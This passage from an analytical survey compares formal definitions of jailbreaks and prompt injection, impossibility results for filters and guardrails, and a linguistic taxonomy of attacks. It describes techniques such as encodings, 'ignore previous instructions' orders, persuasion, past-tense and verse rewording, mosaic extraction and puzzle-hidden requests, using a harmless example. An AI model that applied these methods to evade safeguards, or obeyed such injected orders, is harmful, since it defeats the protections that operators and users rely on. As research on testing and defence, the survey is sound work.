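The judge has to stay fixed, because otherwise a higher probability could reflect a more lenient judge instead of a better text. But a fixed judge repeats its mistakes, so an attacker who searches for the text with the highest probability will favour any text that exploits them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting from many responses can amplify such errors.

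*CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaks similarly. The attacker leaves the forbidden request unchanged and chooses the text around it, *C*, to maximize the probability of a violation. The violation indicator, *V*, depends only on the response, so a model that ignored the request but said something else forbidden would count as jailbroken. Xu and colleagues' judge would not count this as a jailbreak, because the response does not answer the request.

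### What the definitions need and what they leave out

| Definition | What it needs in advance | Plain forbidden request | Attack over several messages | Degrees of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | The developer's task | Included, if malicious | No symbol for the model's earlier replies | The property test is true or false, but human annotators could choose "partially misaligned" |
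| Xu and colleagues | A request the model normally refuses, and a judge | Excluded, unless *τ* may leave the request unchanged | The transformation produces a single prompt | None for a single response |
| Liu and colleagues | Two tasks, and for one measure the correct answer to the injected task | Included only if it displaces another task | The model answers once | Partial scores for tasks such as summarization |
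| Damianakis and Psounis | An objective and a fixed judge | Included only if it overrides an application's or user's instructions | The attacker chooses a single text | None for a single response, but each text has a probability |

The most serious omission is attacks over several messages, in which someone might begin with harmless questions, read each reply and choose the next message accordingly. Xu and colleagues include these attacks in their classification, but their transformation cannot express them because it is a function of the original request alone, while the third message, for example, also depends on the model's first two replies. Damianakis and Psounis treat the order of messages as a matter of delivery and label each message separately. In their formula, a harmless opening question would have almost no chance of meeting the objective by itself, even if the whole attack depended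 on it. A definition could instead evaluate the attacker's strategy, meaning the rule for choosing the next message from the conversation so far, but none of the four does.

The definitions also leave the hardest decision to a judge or to an undefined word. Rao and colleagues write their property test as a function, but its content is an English sentence. Someone still has to decide what it means to follow a task, and the notation does not distinguish a malicious input *x_m* from an ordinary *x*. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* similarly describes an injected prompt as a string designed to make the model execute a "malicious task", without defining "malicious".

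Xu and colleagues call the request "harmful" and ask the judge whether the response fulfils the request's malicious intent. But people can disagree about whether a request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly harmful requests, ten of which concerned political activities. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two; the other seven were borderline. A benchmark would count answers to those two requests as successful jailbreaks even though they would not break the policy.

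Liu and colleagues seem to avoid the difficulty by choosing tasks with known answers, such as spam detection, so that a program can check whether the model answered correctly. If the injected task were to write a persuasive lie, someone would have to judge whether the model had accomplished it. Liu and colleagues also do not define malice. The injected task can be anything the attacker chooses, which leaves open who counts as an attacker, since a recipe site that gives an oven temperature also puts an instruction into the data.

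Damianakis and Psounis require the most of their judge, which must decide both whether the response meets the objective and whether it violates the policy in force. But JUDGE(*R*, *O*) receives only the response and the objective. A Hindi greeting, for example, violates the policy of an English-to-Spanish assistant but is a good answer from a general translator. A judge that cannot see the system prompt cannot tell these cases apart, so the policy has to be built into the judge or written into the objective beforehand.

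Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion *s*, which defines success, from the judge *J*, the person or program that tries to apply it. Testers can then ask how often *J* agrees with *s*, which would make no sense if the judge's verdict defined success. Someone still has to write a good criterion. They point out that defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but have nothing to do with safety.

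### A text that works 2% of the time

Suppose an attacker puts a request that the model normally refuses into a role-play and sends it to the translation assistant. The model gives the forbidden answer 2% of the time. A company that counts a text as a jailbreak only if it works in at least 5% of attempts would not count this one.

The attacker can keep sending it. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.02, that chance is 5.9% after three attempts, which is above the company's threshold, and about 87% after 100.

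None of the four definitions contains a 5% threshold, and they treat the text as follows:

- For Rao and colleagues it is a jailbreak as soon as the attacker sends it, because they define a jailbreak by the attacker's goal. An ideal property test would find about two successes in 100 outputs.
- For Xu and colleagues it is a jailbreak prompt, and it succeeds whenever the judge accepts the response. They write the model as a function with one response per prompt, so the definition does not say what to conclude when two responses pass and 98 fail.
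- Under Liu and colleagues' definition it is an injection on the occasions when the forbidden task replaces the translation. They reduced randomness in their experiments by fixing it in open models and setting it low in closed ones, so the question hardly arose.
- Damianakis and Psounis count it as an injection with a success probability of 0.02. It affects the supremum only if no other text does better.

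A tester therefore has to add a rule for combining attempts. Many benchmarks count a request as answered if any attempt succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose counting a text only if all *k* attempts succeed. With *k* = 2, the role-play's probability of passing would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. They argue that a text that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by chance. That is true for someone who wants to share a jailbreak with others, but an attacker who needs a single answer can try again, so the "any attempt" rule describes that risk better.

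Xu and colleagues measure an attack's stability by calculating its success rate separately for each harmful request and taking the standard deviation of those rates. A lower standard deviation means a more stable attack. However, this does not show how often an attack succeeds. An attack that worked 2% of the time on every request would have a standard deviation of zero, the best possible score, and so would an attack that never worked.

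Comparing success rates calculated under different rules is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

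They also tested repetition alone as an attack. An earlier study had sent 160 plain requests to a version of Llama 2 once each and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, with the model set to choose its words very randomly, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Xu and colleagues' definition excludes these repeated requests because they aren't disguised. Chouldechova and colleagues count them as jailbreaks, so a tester can see how much of another jailbreak's apparent success comes from repetition.

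The 87% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success. If 2% is an average over applications that differ in vulnerability, the figure is lower, because many attempts go to applications where the text rarely works. It falls to 2% if the text always works on 2% of applications and never on the rest.

Attack success is uneven in measured results. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections got past Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

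## What has been proved from the formal definitions

Success rates measure how often known attacks work on particular models. Researchers have also tried to prove that no defence can stop every attack, using definitions like those above and assumptions about the model or its filter.

### Behaviour that training weakens but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might produce, weighted by their probability. They then treat the model's distribution over texts, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved part, *P₋*, and a well-behaved part, *P₊*:

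*P* = *α* *P₋* + (1 − *α*) *P₊*

The weight *α* is the bad part's share before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. By Bayes' rule, a prompt *s* multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by *P₋*(*s*)/*P₊*(*s*), where *P₋*(*s*) and *P₊*(*s*) are the probabilities that the bad and good parts produce *s*. The attacker therefore wants text that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part.

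The main assumption is that the two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, each further sentence must raise the logarithm of that ratio by more than a fixed amount *β* on average, however long the text already is. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by roughly *e^β* or more. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences exists:

(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

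It brings the model's score below *γ* + *ε*, where *γ* is a negative number that the bad part's score never exceeds and *ε* can be as small as the attacker likes.

As an invented example, suppose the bad part starts with a weight of 0.001 and each sentence multiplies its odds by *e*, about 2.7. The odds start at 1 to 999. After seven sentences they are about even, and after 12 they are about 163 to 1, so the bad part has more than 99% of the weight. If better training had cut the starting weight a thousandfold, to one in a million, the attacker would need 19 sentences to pass 99%. That is only seven more, because the length depends only on the logarithm of *α*.

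Wolf and colleagues also examine three common defences. If the developer places a well-behaved text before the user's input, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the application generates *n* answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (log *n*)/*β* more sentences, which is about five for 100 answers when *β* = 1.

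They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract a model's bad part, so they used a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. They fed text from this copy to the original, which began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, as their fitted values of *α* and *β* predicted. In the version of Llama 2 without safety training, *β* was about a fifth as large. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

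The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the two parts stay distinguishable. Language models normally give every possible text some tiny probability, but that alone is not enough for the theorem to show that they are breakable. Suppose safety training includes many long conversations in which a hostile user keeps pushing and the assistant keeps refusing. The well-behaved part then predicts hostile text too, so such text is no longer evidence for the bad part and the odds stop changing. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their formula changes if *β* shrinks as the prompt grows. The theorem also concerns a model with fixed weights and no outside filter. A developer can limit prompt length or, as Wolf and colleagues suggest, steer the model's internal activity while it answers.

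Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion about a more restricted attacker. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible, and conclude that jailbreaks are, in their sense, unpreventable. Developers can still make jailbreaks rarer. When Su, Kempe and Ullrich used their analysis to change the training objective, the model resisted attacks better on two test sets without losing general ability.

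### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish filters that judge what a text means from filters that look for patterns, such as words on a list. The paper gives three arguments that filtering by meaning cannot be perfect.

The proofs begin with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that allowed every harmless program and blocked every harmful one would have to decide such a property, so no filter can be right about every program a model might write.

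Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. Even in theory, a filter can stop every harmful program by blocking all those it cannot verify, though it will also block some harmless ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) treats their result as half of a more general one: a guard can enforce a policy perfectly if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every case. For example, a filter can perfectly enforce a rule against printing a particular phrase, because that rule is decidable.

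Their next argument concerns codes and applies to texts of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code to its output and that the user may know how to decode it. They also require that a filter which blocks a text also block the encoded version, if the recipient can decode it. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, an equal number of each can be paired off. The pairing is itself a code, in which each of the permitted texts stands for a forbidden one. The filter cannot determine whether the user knows this code, so it has to block those permitted texts as well. The only consistent filters therefore permit everything or nothing.

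This proof allows any pairing, including useless ones. For example, a code could make "good morning" stand for a forbidden recipe, but anyone who has that code already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues concede that an attacker would need a code that works without advance knowledge of the output. Simple codes of that kind turn ordinary sentences into gibberish, which a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the proof does not cover a filter that reads the user's instructions along with the output.

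The last argument concerns "mosaic prompts," in which the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and assembles the answers. One example is a harmful program made of functions that are each unremarkable. A judge who saw one answer at a time would have no reason to object.

In the extreme case, a filter lets the model answer only "yes" or "no". The user asks whether the first bit of the forbidden answer is a 1, then asks about the second bit in a new conversation, and so on. At eight bits per character, an answer of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 questions, and the model must base every reply on the same answer.

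Mosaic prompts also require knowledge from the attacker. If a filter stops the translation assistant from printing a silly phrase, a user can get the words one by one and join them, but only if they already know the phrase. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about asking for single letters. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make but easy to combine. A better classifier would not help much in those cases, because each part is harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend older security measures, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

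### Detecting jailbreaks of a stronger model

Rao and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attacker might also jailbreak a model that serves as the judge. Three of them, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, later tried to prove theorems about such concerns in *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), which they label a work in progress. They define a successful jailbreak as a malicious prompt that gets a malicious output from a particular model.

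Their first theorem states that for some models, no classifier can detect jailbreaks with arbitrarily high accuracy. The proof considers the most powerful model that is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, where power means accuracy and alignment together. If a good classifier existed for this model, a developer could combine the two so that the system refuses whenever the classifier detects a jailbreak. The combined system would be better aligned and no less accurate, and therefore more powerful than the most powerful model, which is a contradiction.

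The proof does not work because a perfect classifier would make the combined system no longer vulnerable, so the system could be more powerful than every vulnerable model without contradiction. The assumption that a most powerful vulnerable model exists is also a problem. If a model has at least two working jailbreaks, combining it with a classifier that has memorised one of them gives a system that is better aligned but still vulnerable, so the original was not the most powerful vulnerable model. A most powerful vulnerable model could therefore have only one jailbreak, and a classifier that memorised it would be perfect.

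The theorem might still be true for other reasons. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya say the impossibility holds unless alignment has a fixed definition. If a fixed, computable rule determined which prompts and outputs are malicious, a classifier could apply it to both, so the practical difficulty is writing such a rule.

Their second theorem compares two models, one of which is at least as good as the other at everything and better at something. According to the theorem, the stronger model can detect jailbreaks of the weaker, but the weaker can never detect all jailbreaks of the stronger. They argue that the weaker model must handle some inputs worse, and that it cannot reliably tell an ordinary input of this kind from one with an attack added. For example, a model that has never learned Tamil cannot recognise an attack written in Tamil.

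They tried this with three jailbreaks in Tamil on Llama 2, a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Tamil, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models scored 23, 51 and 88 out of 100, respectively, on Tamil tasks. Each model then judged all nine responses. GPT-4o judged seven correctly, the Tamil version two, and Llama 2 none. But on GPT-4o's three responses, GPT-4o and the Tamil version each got only one right. Nine responses are too few to support a general claim.

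The theorem also assumes that any advantage of the stronger model matters for jailbreaks. If the stronger model is better only at chess, that advantage may not make any jailbreak possible. A weak filter can also block whatever it cannot read. Refusing all Tamil would barely affect an English-to-Spanish assistant, although it would make a general assistant useless to Tamil speakers. A weaker model that cannot detect every jailbreak may still detect most of them.

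Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove a related result much more rigorously, measuring power by computing time. They use time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. To solve the standard puzzle, a computer squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. It apparently has to do the squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the primes.

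In a construction by Ball and colleagues, the attacker locks a forbidden request in a puzzle that looks like random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker substitutes the puzzle for those bits and generates an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem. No filter that runs much faster than the target model can tell this prompt from an ordinary one. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. Ball and colleagues prove that such an attacker and target model exist for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, provided that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. The result avoids two weaknesses of the argument from codes, because the attacker and the target model need no shared secret and the prompt does not look like gibberish.

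However, they designed the target model for the proof. Ordinary models do not recover random bits from the wording of a prompt and then solve a puzzle. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), admits that this behaviour may be contrived, but argues that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in 2016, when a thief used one to take more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Ball and colleagues add that an outside filter should work for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee.

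The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that some models defeat every filter that runs much faster than they do. The article reports that other researchers have used the same gap in computing power to get past filters on commercial models, so the concern is also practical. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability. Their theorem supports this for anyone who wants a guarantee against the worst case, but a filter that uses less computation may still stop most attacks.

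They also prove a theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. In that case, the theorem concerns outputs whose harm becomes apparent only after more computation than the filter can do, so it has little bearing on outputs that are easy to recognise as harmful.

### Broader claims about guardrails and injections

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's unprovable statement is that every program that prints a forbidden prompt *x* is longer than *n*. If a guardrail could prove this for a large *n*, a program shorter than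 *n* could search for the proof and print *x*, which would make the statement false.

This statement is about how short a program can be, which a guardrail does not need to determine. A filter can block every prompt containing the silly phrase without proving anything about the programs that print those prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not show that the unprovable statement corresponds to a prompt the guardrail would miss. A guardrail that accepts only ten approved questions, all with safe answers, is also a counterexample, because no adversarial prompt can get past it.

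Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about *x* is false, so the guardrail's failure to prove it is not a weakness.

For prompt injection, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a narrower proof. It covers only models that process instructions and data through the same internal representation, with nothing enforcing a separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, and untrusted text enters the computation that controls its behaviour. Finite training also cannot guarantee that the model treats every encoding of the same meaning alike. The paper concludes that perfect prevention is impossible for these models.

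Designers can avoid this result by changing the architecture, the kind of fix Willison hoped for in 2022. The paper compares injections to buffer overflows, a flaw in which too much input overwrites a program's memory. Programmers contained that flaw over decades, first with layers of partial defences and eventually with safer programming languages.

### Existence and cost

A proof that an attack exists does not show how hard the attack is to find. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method. Wolf and colleagues give one, but the attacker needs something like a badly behaved copy of the model to write the attack text. Anyone with the weights of an open model can train such a copy, but an attacker who can only send messages to a closed model has to find a substitute.

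A filter can also work well on real traffic even when the general problem is undecidable. No program can recognise every possible computer virus, yet people use virus scanners because they catch many of the viruses in circulation. But attackers adapt to scanners and filters, so one that was accurate on last month's traffic may become less accurate.

Vassilev told NIST that the goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The method, which like the goal does not depend on the proof, is to keep searching for attacks, update the guardrails and plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds.

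Monitoring users can make attacks considerably harder even if the filter doesn't improve. Suppose a filter misses one attempt in 1,000, independently each time, so an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, each account has only about a 1% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 100 accounts as well as the 1,000 attempts.

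The effort a real attack takes is harder to predict than this. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examined attacks that send randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Contrary to earlier work, it found that success does not grow with the number of attempts according to a fixed power law. At high numbers of attempts, the measured curve also depended on the hardest of only 400 test requests. A tester who extrapolates from 1,000 attempts to a million could therefore be badly wrong. Testers can also estimate effort by paying people to attack a system and counting their hours. The tests of Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) took thousands of hours.

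Developers can also seek a guarantee that covers only some inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) defines regions in a classifier's internal representation where harmful texts cluster, then calculates whether the classifier would flag every point in each region. All three toxic-language classifiers it tested failed in every configuration of box-shaped regions. A failure shows that the region contains a point the classifier would miss, but that point may not correspond to any actual sentence.

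## Classifying attacks by linguistic level

The formal definitions represent an attack by a symbol such as *x_m* and don't specify how the attacker wrote it. Rao and colleagues found that the existing lists of techniques were ad hoc and had no theory behind them, and doubted that anyone could list every technique. They based a more systematic scheme on linguistics, since attacks exploit the way language works. Linguists describe a sentence at several levels, from the letters on the page to what the speaker is trying to achieve. Rao and colleagues sort techniques into five levels: orthographic, lexical, morpho-syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. They use these terms "in an analogical fashion", so a category does not always match the linguistic definition of its name.

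### The five levels

Orthography covers the script and spelling of a language. An orthographic attack keeps the words but changes how they look or how a computer represents them. Rao and colleagues name no sub-types but give three examples: leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("h3ll0"); Base64, which encodes any data as ordinary characters; and transliteration, which writes the words in a foreign script. Suppose the translation assistant has a filter that blocks any message containing the silly phrase. A user could write the phrase in leetspeak and ask the assistant to restore the usual spelling. This works if the filter fails to detect the altered phrase but the model can still decode it.

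Lexical attacks rely on particular words or phrases. The only example at this level is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that a computer program found by trial. The program repeatedly swaps parts of the string, using calculations from inside a model to choose swaps that make the wanted answer more likely. Such attacks exploit whatever a model has learned to associate with an exact string. A similar but harmless string is "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of several odd tokens that can disrupt a GPT model's output. Rao and colleagues mention it elsewhere in their paper without assigning it a level. They name no sub-types of lexical attack, and the appendix's table of example attacks omits this level.

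Morphology concerns the forms of words, and syntax concerns how words combine into sentences. The only named sub-type of morpho-syntactic attack is text completion as instruction, in which the attacker leaves a sentence unfinished. For example, a user might type "The assistant stopped translating and printed the silly phrase, which was". A language model first learns to continue text, and to finish this sentence it has to stop translating.

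Semantics is the study of literal meaning. Rao and colleagues name two sub-types of semantic attack. In direct instruction, the attacker tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and gives it a new task, as in the early attacks on GPT-3. This exploits the model's training to follow instructions. In few-shot hacking, the attacker supplies misleading examples. For instance, the attacker could give the translation assistant three English sentences, each with the silly phrase as its Spanish "translation", then a fourth with no translation. This exploits the model's ability to work out a task from examples.

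Pragmatics is about what people mean in context, beyond the literal sense of their words. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but at dinner it is a request. Pragmatic attacks exploit a model's ability to pick up this kind of meaning. The level includes persuasion, promises, hints and role-play, and it has three named sub-types:

- In instruction repetition, the attacker insists or pleads, for example by asking for the silly phrase three times and adding that it would mean a lot to them.
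- In indirect task deflection, the attacker disguises one task as another. An assistant that will not print the phrase might still write a short program that prints it.
- In cognitive hacking, the attacker invents a situation that seems to justify the answer, such as a game in which the assistant plays a parrot that knows only the silly phrase. DAN belongs here.

The term "cognitive hacking" comes from computer security, where it means tricking people into changing their behaviour. Rao and colleagues add that they do not believe models are capable of cognition.

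### Which feature is pivotal?

Most of these examples also depend on meaning. An assistant that decodes a leetspeak instruction still has to interpret it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and call an attack semantic only if its meaning plays the "most pivotal role". They do not explain how to tell which feature of an attack is the most pivotal.

One test is to remove a feature and see whether the attack still works. Suppose a user orders the translation assistant, in leetspeak, to print the silly phrase. If a filter blocks the order in normal spelling but misses the leetspeak version, the attack depends on the spelling and is orthographic. If the application has no filter and the assistant obeys the order in either spelling, the leetspeak contributes nothing and the attack is semantic. The same text can therefore belong to different levels in different applications. That is awkward for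 a classification of how attackers build texts, especially as Rao and colleagues assume that attackers usually do not know which model they are attacking.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes how a security ranking tests models, avoids deciding which part of an attack matters more by giving the parts different roles. A core strategy carries the harmful request and can work as an attack by itself, while a transformation, such as an encoding, changes the content. An encoded order combines the two. Rao and colleagues could describe it in much the same way, because they allow several labels for one text. But if an encoded order can be both orthographic and semantic, there is little need for the rule about the pivotal feature.

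Few-shot hacking is another difficult case. The example in Rao and colleagues' paper gives sentences with the wrong sentiment labels and ends with an empty label for the model to fill in. That ending closely resembles an unfinished sentence, which would make the attack morpho-syntactic. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark for attack detectors, puts few-shot hacking in a group that covers both meaning and structure. Its version lists ordinary questions with ordinary answers, none of them misleading, and ends with the forbidden question and a blank for the answer. If a model answers that question, the pattern of questions and answers is a more likely cause than a changed meaning of the task.

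The machine-made string fits its level least well. Linguists treat a word as a form paired with a meaning, but this string has no meaning and many of its parts are not words. It counts as lexical only because the attack depends on the exact string. Damianakis and Psounis regard the optimisation that produces such strings as a way of searching for attacks, and they classify the result by its appearance, usually as a meaningless sequence within their obfuscation class. Waibl and colleagues also group such strings with encodings. They include only typical patterns, since a string found by optimisation is tied to the model the attacker used to find it.

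Papers don't even use the names of the levels consistently. *Legilimens* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on filtering harmful content, divides jailbreaks into semantic and syntactic transformations. It counts role-play as semantic and encoding as syntactic, though it also calls Base64 an orthographic transformation. Rao and colleagues' own appendix labels its leetspeak example "syntactical transformation". Anyone who merges datasets by matching the words "semantic" and "syntactic" will therefore group role-plays with direct orders, and ciphers with unfinished sentences.

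### Earlier lists of attacks

Rao and colleagues tested their scheme by fitting earlier lists of attacks into it. The most varied list came from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails.

| Level | Attacks placed there |
|---|---|
| Orthographic | Base64 and its variants, leetspeak, a simple letter cipher, removal of vowels, automatic obfuscation, automatic splitting of the request, one combined attack, **poems, style changes** |
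| Lexical | Distractors |
| Morpho-syntactic | Prefix injection, which makes the answer begin with set words |
| Semantic | Few-shot examples in a data format, and refusal suppression, which tells the model not to refuse |
| Pragmatic | Several role-plays, "developer mode", a hostile system prompt, an attack named after Wikipedia, another combined attack, **poems, style changes** |

Every attack fit into a level, but some of the placements are hard to explain. This classification puts distractors at the lexical level, while Damianakis and Psounis describe them as unrelated material that buries the instruction. An attacker could replace every word of that material with other unrelated words, so the attack doesn't depend on any particular word. Prefix injection usually orders the model to start its answer in a certain way, so it is both a direct instruction and a way to exploit the model's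 tendency to continue text.

Poems and style changes appear twice, and Rao and colleagues do not say why. One possible reason is that their scheme allows two labels, and a poem has both an unusual layout and a recognisable genre. Another is that "poems" covers two different attacks, since an attacker can write the request in verse or ask for the answer in verse. Damianakis and Psounis separate these, treating the first as obfuscation and the second as a constraint on the form of the response.

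The other lists fall mostly at the pragmatic level. Rao and colleagues classify all eight DAN variants they took from Shen and colleagues as pragmatic. Of the three broad categories in a 2023 survey by Mozes and colleagues, they classify obfuscation as mostly orthographic, virtualization (setting the request in an imaginary scene) as mostly pragmatic, and code injection as mostly semantic, though it "could be pragmatic as well".

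### How much the pragmatic level holds

A list of persuasion techniques better shows how broad the pragmatic level is. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, argue that earlier attackers had treated models as algorithms or as followers of instructions. They asked what happens when someone tries to persuade a model as they would a person. They collected 40 techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language processing. They report grouping these into 13 strategies, but their table lists 15.

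The table lists 31 of the techniques as ethical, including logical appeal, expert endorsement, compliments, storytelling and time pressure. It lists the other nine, such as threats, false promises and rumours, as unethical because they have negative effects on the person being persuaded. Each technique has a definition and an example about persuading someone to stop smoking. The example for logical appeal lists the health risks of smoking and the benefits of quitting.

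With the translation assistant, a user relying on expert endorsement might claim that language teachers recommend printing the silly phrase. A user relying on time pressure might claim to need it within a minute. The spelling, grammar and request can stay the same while the reason for complying changes. Only one of the strategies, which has two techniques, is called "linguistics-based". The distinctions between techniques come from social science, and it isn't obvious how to draw them in a linguistic scheme.

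Differences between techniques at the pragmatic level matter in practice. Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain request using whichever persuasion technique they named. They first tried 40 techniques on 42 harmful requests from 14 risk areas. They then retrained the rewriter on its successes and used it to attack three 2023 models, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a success rate above 92% within ten tries. Naming only the pragmatic level would not have specified how to rewrite a request. Similarly, a tester who tries one role-play and marks that level as covered has learned little about threats or flattery.

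The 40 techniques do not cover the whole level, because Zeng and colleagues treat role-play and imaginary scenes as separate from persuasion. The boundary between them is not always clear. Zeng and colleagues classify the "grandma" exploit as an emotional appeal, but it would count as cognitive hacking under Rao and colleagues' scheme because the model plays a character. Damianakis and Psounis label it as both a persona and an appeal for sympathy.

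Rao and colleagues' five levels divide attacks unevenly, with three for the form of a text and only one, the pragmatic level, for nearly everything that people do with it. Damianakis and Psounis also translated the levels into their own six classes, which shows this unevenness. The orthographic and lexical levels both fall into one class, obfuscation, while the pragmatic level spreads over four: manipulation of the instruction, social engineering, scenario framing and control of the output. All 40 persuasion techniques fit into seven groups within social engineering.

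### Translation, tense and verse

Later research has tested several ways of rewording a request that Rao and colleagues either left out or placed without explanation.

They mention foreign scripts but not translation into another language, and they tested only attacks in English. A request translated into Zulu differs from the English version in both words and grammar, but a good translation keeps the meaning. That counts against classifying translation at the semantic level, but no other single level seems pivotal.

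Recent schemes tend to treat translation as a kind of encoding. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups Base64 with low-resource languages, which have little training data, and Waibl and colleagues do much the same. *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (2025), a French study, describes switching between languages as a hybrid of orthographic and semantic techniques. Damianakis and Psounis classify translation as obfuscation if the attacker writes the request in another language, and as manipulation of the instruction if the attacker asks the model to translate it.

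Waibl and colleagues left translations into widely used languages out of their benchmark because models receive so much safety training in those languages. Translating a request into French changes the same linguistic levels as translating it into Zulu, so the level cannot explain why one translation is more likely to work than the other. The amount of safety training in each language explains the difference better. Translation may also fail to preserve the request's meaning. Of 720 requests they translated into low-resource languages, 74 still failed a quality check after five attempts.

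A change of tense seems easier to classify. For example, "How do people make a layer cake?" becomes "How did people make layer cakes in the past?" *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in the past tense, and also in the future tense. Changing the tense changes verb forms, so the attack should be morpho-syntactic, although it has nothing in common with an unfinished sentence.

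*PAST2HARM* (2026), which applies the technique to models that handle images as well as text, supports that label. It argues that safety training mostly shows models refusing present-tense requests, because people normally phrase harmful requests that way. Models therefore learn to refuse a wording, and a past-tense version keeps the content without the features that trigger a refusal.

But the change of tense also changes what the user seems to want. Someone who asks in the present tense seems to want a recipe, while someone who asks in the past tense could be a historian. Damianakis and Psounis classify the change as scenario framing because it moves the request to another time, which would make it pragmatic. A tester could separate the two explanations with a present-tense question set in the past, such as "It is 1890. How does a baker make a layer cake?" The setting would be responsible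 if this version worked as well as the past tense, and the verb form would be responsible if it failed.

Verse is the hardest of the three to assign to a linguistic level. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems containing harmful requests and sent them to 25 models. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. They then had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, which raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%. The rate for verse varied from about 5% for Anthropic's models to 72% for DeepSeek's. The paper illustrates the pattern with a harmless poem about a baker guarding a secret oven, which ends by asking how to make a layered cake.

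Bisconti and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the "surface form" of poetry and describe their method as stylistic obfuscation, citing Rao and colleagues for this group of techniques. They list metre, figurative language, unusual words and narrative framing as possible causes, but they did not test which are responsible. Unusual words are lexical, metaphor concerns meaning, and a story about a baker is pragmatic because it provides a context. Metre is a pattern of sound, which none of the five levels covers.

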